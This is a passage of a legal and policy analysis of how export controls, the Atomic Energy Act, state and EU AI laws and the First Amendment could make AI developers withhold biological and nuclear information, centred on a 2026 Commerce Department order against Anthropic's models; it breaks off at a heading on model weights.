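Companies test their models partly to find out whether the models will give such answers. Testers ask a model to design pathogen sequences, write matching laboratory protocols or plan how to obtain materials, and they try to get around its safeguards. If the model gives such an answer, the test may produce a document that the company cannot lawfully show to some of its own staff.

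Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this discourages good testing. Many of the best biosecurity specialists are foreign. A paper in Science by experts at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, for example, exposed gaps in the screening of DNA orders and helped to fix them. A first licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. A company can delay its model, keep foreigners off the team or risk a penalty. Fixing a weakness can raise the same problem, because the engineers need to see what the testers found.

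The problem is probably smaller under the Commerce Department's rules than this account first suggests. Most of the foreign experts the paper discusses come from Canada, Britain and the European Union, which all belong to the Australia Group, and the paper acknowledges that the no-licence treatment may be enough for many teams. The Commerce and State Departments can also approve repeated transfers to named people for several years. The State Department's rules are a more serious obstacle because they have no comparable no-licence treatment for allies when a test concerns weaponising anthrax.

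On October 27, 2025, OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for general authorisations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licences. The complaint supports Bloomfield and colleagues' legal reasoning, but neither documents tests that companies delayed or dropped.

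The paper recommends that both departments issue guidance and create narrow exceptions. An approved organisation could work with specialists from low-risk countries if it screened its staff, kept records and accepted audits. This would be a small change to the Commerce rules, because BIS already lets most of those countries receive similar information. The paper also argues that the present rules give developers a good reason to test models before release, because a developer may be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gives controlled information to foreigners.

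Later government action has only partly helped testers. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary system in which developers can give federal officials access to a model up to 30 days before release, S&P Global (2026) reports. That makes it easier to involve the government, but the difficulty OpenAI had raised was about licences. Ten days later, a Commerce Department order against Anthropic cut off Britain's AI Security Institute from models it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

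### The order of June 12, 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days after the company released Fable 5. It was an is-informed letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for specified exports. BIS can use one to impose a requirement immediately, without publishing a draft rule for comment. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees in the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

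The concern was cybersecurity, not biology. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the demonstration had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

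Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power, according to an export control expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The statute has a procedure for identifying such technologies, which includes interagency consultation and public notice. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that procedure. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. He was describing how BIS issues is-informed letters, which explains the department's usual practice but doesn't settle whether the emerging-technology section required more.

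The military-intelligence ground had some factual support, since a model that finds software flaws would interest foreign spies. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians. Commerce had fairly regularly used is-informed letters to restrict chip sales to specific companies, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains, but a letter covering every foreigner was new.

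### Whether a model is "technology"

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three possible targets of the order: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Model weights fit most easily into export control law, because a person who receives the weights has received the model itself. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights would mainly have affected foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that some of those employees might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

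In January 2025, under the Biden administration, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of certain advanced models under export control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and stopped enforcing it. The formal repeal came much later, and Gayed (2026) reported it on December 2, 2026, in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. So when Lutnick was restricting whole models in June 2026, his department still had a narrower rule on weights that it declined to enforce.

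Calling a model "technology" is also a problem because technology must be necessary for developing, producing or using some other item, and the letter did not say which item Fable or Mythos was necessary for. The regulation's definition does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording back to at least 1996, long before anyone had systems like these in mind.

The theory about answers avoids much of this difficulty. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a controlled item, the answer itself may be technology, and the company has clearly released it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick did not rely on this theory. He named the models rather than particular answers, and he identified no controlled items that the answers would help someone make. A ban on all use would also depend on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not stop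 the dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

### Whether using a model is an export

For ordinary customers, the government needed to show that asking a model a question counts as receiving the model. But in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user received no technology or source code. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

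Harvard Law Review points to two more reasons for doubt, both in the regulations. When BIS revised its definition of "release" in 2016, it explained that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as a release, because it reveals nothing. The deemed-export rule also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. BIS therefore does not treat giving a foreigner object code in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it.

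Commerce's best reply involves distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, have copied abilities this way. Harvard Law Review compares this with reconstructing source code and argues that the mere possibility should not matter. That may dismiss Commerce's reply too quickly, because distillation is no longer just a theoretical risk. It could justify limits on customers who send suspicious volumes of questions, but it is a poor reason to block ordinary use, such as an engineer in Toronto asking for help with a spreadsheet.

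Congress also seemed to think that the law did not yet cover remote use. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate it, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill's Senate sponsors had said in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Sen. McCormick, 2025) that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access. Judges usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted, so this is supporting evidence at most. The old opinions are stronger evidence because they record how the agency itself read its regulations. An agency can change its reading, but a court would expect it to explain why, and a private letter that did not discuss the change would be a weak explanation.

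On these arguments, Commerce had a good claim over foreign employees who handled the weights and a weak one over nearly everybody else.

### How the dispute ended

The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but he kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

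On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Lutnick kept the theory behind the restriction, since his letter still referred to the "deemed export" of the models (quoted in Cybersecurity News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

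Meanwhile, on June 23, Legion LegalTech, a small company in San Jose, California, had sued the government in Washington. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It also claimed that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which a separate statute on economic sanctions protects. That argument looked weaker because Commerce had not relied on the sanctions statute. A later challenger could raise free speech directly, as programmers did in the 1990s over encryption software.

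Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether the order was legal. Fouchier's challenge and the Progressive case also ended without a final ruling on the power the government had used. Short restrictions are hard to test in court because the challenger usually gets what they wanted before a judge can rule.

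The lack of a ruling leaves officials with considerable influence, because they may not need to issue an order if they can credibly threaten one, even one that a court would eventually reject. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the June executive order. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the same order rules out mandatory licensing of advanced models. On the day of the partial relief for Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had shown the government the models before launch and limited the release at the government's request.

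Commerce was more careful when it next dealt with remote use. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on shipping chips. The rule controls the hardware according to how its owner will use it, so Commerce does not have to argue that remote use is itself an export. The rule also does little to restrict biological information from chatbots, since asking a chatbot about a virus takes hardly any computing power.

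The House bill would give BIS a firmer basis for regulating remote use. It was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

### What this power could do about biology

Commerce would have a better case in biology than it had in June. Ricin, Nipah virus and the 1918 flu virus are already on its control list, so it could name the items that a model's answer would help someone produce. Just Security notes that the 2018 Act also lets Commerce send is-informed letters about activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Biological weapons clearly belong in that group, so Commerce would not need to invoke military intelligence.

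A carefully written letter might require a company to get a licence before its models give foreigners unpublished technical help with listed pathogens. The company could comply by filtering those answers without shutting down the model. The legal argument would then concern what a foreign user had received, which is a much stronger basis than the user's access to the model. Such a letter could arrive in a day and apply to a private company that takes no federal money, which the funding policies of 2026 cannot do.

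Such a letter would still miss much of what worries governments. Anthropic's warning in September was about people with basic training who want to make a known weapon. They might gain most from a patient explanation of methods already in the literature, which the published-information exclusion protects. The export rules work better against a new technique, which would matter most to experts. They also do little about models whose weights are already public, because the regulations exclude software that has spread widely.

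The largest gap is that US citizens and permanent residents can receive controlled technology inside the country without a licence, for any purpose that no other law forbids. R Street notes that the June order did not stop an American from questioning the model and forwarding its answers abroad. If the answers were controlled technology, forwarding them would itself be an export and could need a licence, but officials could act only if they learned about the private email.

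Export law can affect Americans indirectly. They lost access to Fable and Mythos in June because Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality at short notice. A company that already checks who its customers are could keep serving Americans while blocking foreigners. Anthropic's arrangement for approved biomedical organisations comes close to this, and the June 26 exemption also worked from a list. As companies get better at checking identity, export orders will restrict Americans less. An official who openly wanted an export order to restrict Americans would also have trouble in court, because Congress gave Commerce power over exports, not over what Americans may read.

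The exception is a Commerce rule about Americans' own conduct. It prohibits US persons, without authorisation, from providing any service they know "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons, in the United States or anywhere else. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that the rule could frighten safety testers who get a model to describe such work, though they think honest testing should be lawful. The rule could in principle apply to an AI company that knowingly helped an American build a biological weapon, but a company that answers a virology question from a customer it has no reason to suspect does not have that knowledge.

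## What existing law can require of AI developers

Export law lets the US government restrict what an AI company gives to foreigners, but gives it much less control over what the company tells Americans. A government that wants a model to withhold biological information from everyone needs power over the developer. The United States may already have that power for nuclear weapons information. For biology, American law mainly requires large developers to write and publish safety plans, while the European Union and China can go further.

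### Whether a model's answer can be Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act covers "all data" on nuclear weapons and makes no exception for computer-generated data. Zhang and Henderson, who study AI and law at Princeton University, argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model may therefore be communicating Restricted Data if it gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb. They believe the energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate a suspect model's answers. The Attorney General could also ask for an injunction.

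They apply this argument even to a model that assembled its answer from public sources. Relying on the injunction against The Progressive, they see a "high chance" of liability in such a case. That is too confident, because Judge Warren's order does not bind other judges and rested on his finding that Howard Morland's article contained an unpublished concept. A chatbot that repeats declassified facts about the Manhattan Project adds no such concept. The argument is stronger for a model that arrives at something new.

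A developer may be unable to tell when that has happened, because it can't compare an answer with secrets it is not allowed to see. Working with the government can help. From April 2024, nuclear specialists at the Energy Department tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would share dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Zhang and Henderson doubt that private arrangements like this will be enough once smaller companies have equally capable models. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and a procedure that any developer can use.

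A prosecutor would find it harder to prove the developer's state of mind. Even the lesser of the Act's two offences requires reason to believe that someone will misuse the data. Zhang and Henderson suggest that companies' own warnings could serve as evidence, and they quote Anthropic's October 2024 statement that its models were getting "substantially closer" to posing real risks, including nuclear and biological ones. They also think Warren inferred the magazine's state of mind from the danger of the article, so a court might infer a developer's from the danger of a model's answer.

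Both points can be disputed. A company can believe that future models will be dangerous without having reason to think that a particular user will misuse a particular answer. Warren was deciding whether to stop an article that the editors had read and meant to print, whereas a prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that a company was guilty over an answer its employees may never have seen. Using warnings as evidence of guilt would also give companies a good reason to stop issuing them.

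Zhang and Henderson argue that if a developer publishes weights from which anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets, those weights may be born secret from the moment training encodes the information. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the model's answers, perhaps only the answers are secret. The distinction makes practical sense because filters offer little protection once the weights are public.

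The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject, so a bomb design is Restricted Data whether it is locked in a safe or printed in a newspaper. If a model's weights contain Restricted Data, they still contain it when the company keeps them on its own servers. Filtering the model's output affects only whether the company discloses the data. The company would therefore take a legal risk whenever it sent the weights to a data centre run by another firm. A court would also have trouble ordering a narrow remedy, because engineers cannot reliably find and remove the part of a model that holds a particular piece of knowledge.

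The Energy Department's rules are another obstacle. The secretary or deputy secretary must personally classify any privately generated information, and neither can classify an answer the model has not yet written. The historical evidence is also weaker than Zhang and Henderson suggest, because they treat as settled the disputed claim that the government classified John Aristotle Phillips's student paper on the atomic bomb.

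Finally, Zhang and Henderson warn that the Act could override state laws on AI. They argue that it has no clause preserving state law, so the federal government may already have exclusive authority over dangerous nuclear information. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

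The Atomic Energy Act does not override all state law on nuclear matters. One section preserves the states' authority to regulate for purposes other than protection against radiation. In 1984 the Supreme Court held, in a case about plutonium contamination at a fuel plant, that the Act did not stop a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law. A court could still decide that nuclear secrets are a purely federal matter. Biology has no equivalent federal secrecy law, so a state law on biological information could not be struck down on this ground.

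Zhang and Henderson themselves question whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if ordinary people can use a chatbot to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on later steps in making a weapon. That advice suits nuclear weapons better than biological ones, because biological materials are much harder to guard.

### What federal law requires on biology

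The Congressional Research Service found in November 2026 that no federal statute gives an agency broad authority over AI, either in general or in biology. The law firm Paul Weiss describes the federal rules as a mix of executive orders and export directives. The criminal laws on biological weapons do not specify what developers must leave out of a model or which questions they must block.

An agency could not fill this gap alone. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of how the government might constrain dangerous AI, treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research but stresses that an agency's authority must come from Congress.

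In 2023 President Biden used an existing statute, the Defense Production Act, to order developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests. The reporting threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, so the order would have applied to fairly small specialised systems. It did not require companies to remove the dangerous abilities they reported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

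Members of Congress have introduced bills on AI and biological threats, and Anthropic proposed its own framework in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic's proposal would make developers of advanced models test for catastrophic risks, reduce them, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. It would legally require much of what the leading companies already do.

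### The June 2026 order on pre-release review

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to design a system through which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". A developer can give officials access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

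This system would do little about biology even if every company joined. The order does not mention biology, and models qualify based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A model that gave expert advice on viruses but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The Next Web reported that companies can refuse to take part without penalty. Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, finds that only reputation and public scrutiny push them to participate.

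Outsiders can't easily check what the government asks of those who accept. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. On September 9 a group of advocates urged Trump to do so, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards.)

Critics think the system is voluntary in name only. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, points to the June export order against Anthropic and to OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI reportedly received the administration's approval for a broad launch on July 8.

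These events are good evidence of pressure, but they don't show that the government punished anyone for declining a review. Officials had 60 days to design the framework, so Anthropic had nothing yet to decline when the export order arrived on June 12. OpenAI's case is stronger evidence of pressure, because the company held back a product that no law prevented it from selling. A company that refuses a review today faces no fine, but it has to consider whether the Commerce Department might send it a letter like the one Anthropic received, as the head of the department's export bureau has more or less told Congress.

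The Center for American Progress also worries that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says as a condition of its release. It gives no example, but this may be the easiest way for the current administration to get a biological topic blocked. A developer that wanted a quick launch might agree, and nobody outside would know there was a demand to challenge.

### The White House Accord

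The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, does mention biology. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry.
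2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports.

All four concern how a company supervises itself. A company could satisfy them even if its model answered any question about viruses, as long as it monitored the risk and dealt with the problems its own staff and auditors identified. The accord lets each company decide what counts as a problem.

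The companies have since accepted some deadlines. They agreed to hire the outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. By the end of the year, they will also publish a plan for technical safeguards in fields that include biosecurity, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. That plan could cover withholding in more detail than the accord does, but the companies will write it themselves.

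The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so it might pursue a company that broke its public promise, but companies that never signed made no such promise. The signatories and the administration disagree about what should follow. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws.

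Liu explains how a voluntary standard can become binding without a new statute. In 2014 the National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary guidance on cybersecurity. Three years later the White House required federal agencies to follow it, and agencies that followed it poorly risked trouble over their technology budgets. Government contractors had to adapt, and several states then gave companies that followed such standards some legal protection after a data breach. By contrast, the Obama administration's voluntary privacy principles never became law, because they targeted companies whose budgets the White House did not control.

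The government buys a lot of AI, so it could use the same method. But a purchase contract would most naturally cover the version that federal employees use. If officials asked a supplier to remove some virology from that version, the supplier could still sell the full version to the public.

### California and New York

State legislatures have imposed the clearest legal duties on American developers, though they first considered much stricter ones. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban. Neither ban became law, and the newsletter article *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* describes how both states ended up with transparency requirements instead of safety duties.

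California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must each write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide which model abilities are too dangerous, reduce the danger and protect their model weights from theft.

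The law covers biology through its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon. The law does not specify which viruses or methods matter or what the company must do about them, but it requires the company to decide and to publish its decisions.

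The definition excludes information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is better drafted than the one for published information in the export rules. If a model combines several papers into a new method, the public cannot get that method elsewhere, so the exclusion probably does not apply. But like the export rules, the law may not cover a model's help with a known method.

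New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The two laws still differ in some details:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Process | Write and follow a safety framework | Write and follow a safety framework |
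| Disclosure | Publish the framework and a report on each new model | Publish the framework and a report on each new model |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Biological content that a model must withhold | None | None |

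The duty to follow the framework gives these laws more force than the table suggests. If a company voluntarily promises in its published framework to block help with biological weapons, California's attorney general can sue it for failing to do so. The company can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When Anthropic loosened its biology filters in August 2026, it would have violated SB 53 only if its framework had promised stricter ones.

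### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House passed a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) describes a last-minute attempt by Republicans that November to attach a similar provision to the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed.

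Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025, that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over AI laws it considers unconstitutional, for example because they burden interstate commerce. In the same order, he told the Commerce Department to use $42 billion in broadband money as leverage. According to the newsletter, California had the most to lose, with a share of $1.8 billion.

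An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. A state willing to give up the money can keep its law. The administration has since asked Congress for a national policy. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still listed it as a proposal in July (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026). The proposal would limit what states may do and protect AI companies from federal restrictions on speech. If Congress accepted both parts, American governments at every level would have less power to make a model withhold biological information.

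### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce the danger from general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes as a positive duty to mitigate harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its hardware. The preamble's examples of systemic risk include lower barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers that publish their models' weights have the same duties.

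The details are in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. It requires signatories to examine four risks for every such model, including help with biological and similar weapons. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept. If a model exceeds that level, they must reduce the risk or else restrict, delay or withdraw the model.

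The Code also lists measures that a company might use, including filtering the training data, filtering questions and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to approved users. These are nearly all the ways to keep an AI system from providing knowledge. The Code does not require any of them in every case, but a company that used none of them on a model with dangerous biological abilities would have trouble showing that it had done enough.

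Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it complies in some other way. An American company that declines the White House's review has no comparable duty.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask for access to the weights or source code. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated" concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to take measures against that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models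 that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

It is uncertain how strictly the Commission will use these powers. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* notes that courts needed more than a decade to work out the liability of search engines and predicts the same for language models. Companies that follow the Code will probably argue that doing so should reduce their liability, but the Act does not guarantee a reduction.

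### Britain and China

Britain has relied mainly on cooperation. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models for biological and other risks, but developers give it access by agreement, and the institute cannot order them to change anything.

British criminal law is stricter than its American equivalent, however. Section 54 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to provide instruction in making or using biological weapons, including instruction made available to the general public. Prosecutors do not have to begin by proving a criminal purpose, which the American ban on teaching people to make weapons requires, but a defendant has a defence if the purpose had nothing to do with terrorism. An AI company would presumably rely on that defence, and it would have a good chance of succeeding because it sells a general assistant.

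China regulates what AI models may generate more directly than any of these governments. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, prohibit content that endangers national security, promotes terrorism or breaks other laws. A company that finds its service producing illegal content must stop the output, correct the model, for example through further training, and report the matter to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and must register their algorithms with the government.

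A Chinese technical standard from 2024 also sets numerical targets for refusals. It calls for developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and to show that the model refuses at least 95 percent of those used in a test. To discourage excessive caution, it limits refusals of acceptable questions to 5 percent. China developed this system mainly to control political speech, but regulators could add questions on virology without changing how it works. A nonbinding, government-backed safety framework from the same year already advises developers to exclude sensitive data on biological weapons from training.

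The Interim Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not cover a laboratory that uses a model only for its own research. They also do nothing about copies of a Chinese model's weights that someone abroad has downloaded.

### Who could order a model to withhold one method

Suppose a journal has published a method for making a listed virus spread more easily, and a government wants every public chatbot to stop explaining it.

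The US government could ask the companies to comply, and they might agree, but no statute lets it order them to. The Atomic Energy Act does not cover viruses, the June order covers hacking and disclaims any power to license models, and the accord depends on the companies' consent. An export order could restrict a chatbot's unpublished technical help to foreigners, but this method has already been published in a journal. California and New York could punish a company for breaking its own published promise to block such material, but they could not dictate what it promises.

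The European Commission has a stronger legal basis. It could evaluate a model, conclude that its help with dangerous viruses creates a systemic risk, and ask the developer to block that help. The Act's reference to measures against risk seems broad enough to include a filter. But the Commission would have to show a risk on a European scale, and one method that anyone can read in a journal might not pose one. An order covering a whole category of assistance would be easier to justify than an order naming a single paper. The developer could challenge either order in the EU's courts, which must consider freedom of expression and proportionality.

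Only China could clearly give the order as described, because its regulators already decide what chatbots may tell the public and need not prove that a particular answer would contribute to a catastrophe. Even they would have trouble with a model already on people's own computers. Paul Weiss similarly says that American action after a release may not work for open models.

Congress could give an American agency a power like the Commission's, with a duty to reduce biological risk and a procedure for enforcing it. An order to remove one named subject from a model's answers would look much more like censorship, and a developer would have a strong incentive to argue that the First Amendment protects those answers.

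## Whether AI models and their answers are protected speech

A developer's chance of winning that argument depends partly on what the government restricts. The government could tell developers what to leave out of their training data, limit who may hold a model's weights, or ban certain answers. Any of these rules could also affect users, who have their own right to receive information. American courts have decided few cases about AI, so lawyers on both sides rely on older rulings about computer code, data, social media and the mail.

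### What the encryption and DVD cases decided

In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, needed a licence to share an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish either the source code (the text programmers write and read) or a paper explaining the method. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, describes the court rulings that followed. A trial judge held that the paper and the source code were both speech, and thought the same of object code, the version a computer runs. A Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed about source code, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other much as mathematicians use equations. It also held that source code does not lose protection just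 because a computer can turn it into working software. The panel expressly left object code undecided.

The panel's opinion in Bernstein is no longer binding because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it after agreeing to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then settled and let Bernstein post his work. Other courts still cite the opinion for its reasoning.

Junger v. Daley concerned Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The decision is still binding precedent in the four states the court covers.

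The government's best precedent is Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), about a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did on a computer rather than any idea it expressed.

This reasoning is hard to apply to a chatbot's explanation of virology. The DVD program worked even if nobody read it, whereas an explanation in English has no effect until a person understands it and decides to act on it. Some biological answers are more like the DVD program, such as commands a model writes for a laboratory robot, or a DNA sequence that a customer sends straight to a synthesis machine. In those cases, the government could plausibly argue that it is regulating what the output does.

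### Training data

If a law required developers to leave papers on virus transmission out of their training data, a developer challenging it would probably cite Sorrell v. IMS Health (2011). Pharmacies were selling records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to plan sales visits. Vermont barred the sale or use of these records for marketing unless the doctor consented. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that creating and sharing information counts as speech, and that limiting how people may use information they already have can restrict their speech.

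The government would answer that Sorrell concerned people who wanted to speak to doctors. The Court did not have to decide whether the records themselves were speech, because Vermont had singled out certain speakers and messages. A rule on training data would only stop a company from processing the papers by machine, and its scientists could still read, discuss and print them.

The developer has the better argument if the law restricts training on papers because of their subject, to keep readers from learning what is in them. The government's only concern with the training is then what the model will later tell people. A rule against training on stolen patient records would be much easier to defend, because its purpose would be unrelated to the model's answers.

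A current case about training data raises a different issue. California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data since January 1, 2026. xAI sued, claiming that the law forces it to speak and to reveal trade secrets, as Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. A federal trial judge refused to block the law while the case continues. On November 18 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse that decision, and the court had not published a ruling by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

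The Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* describes a brief in which free-speech lawyers support California on the First Amendment claim. They argue that governments should have considerable freedom to require accurate information about commercial products. That argument would not help a government that wanted to remove virology papers from a company's data, because requiring a company to describe its data is very different from choosing the data.

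### Weights

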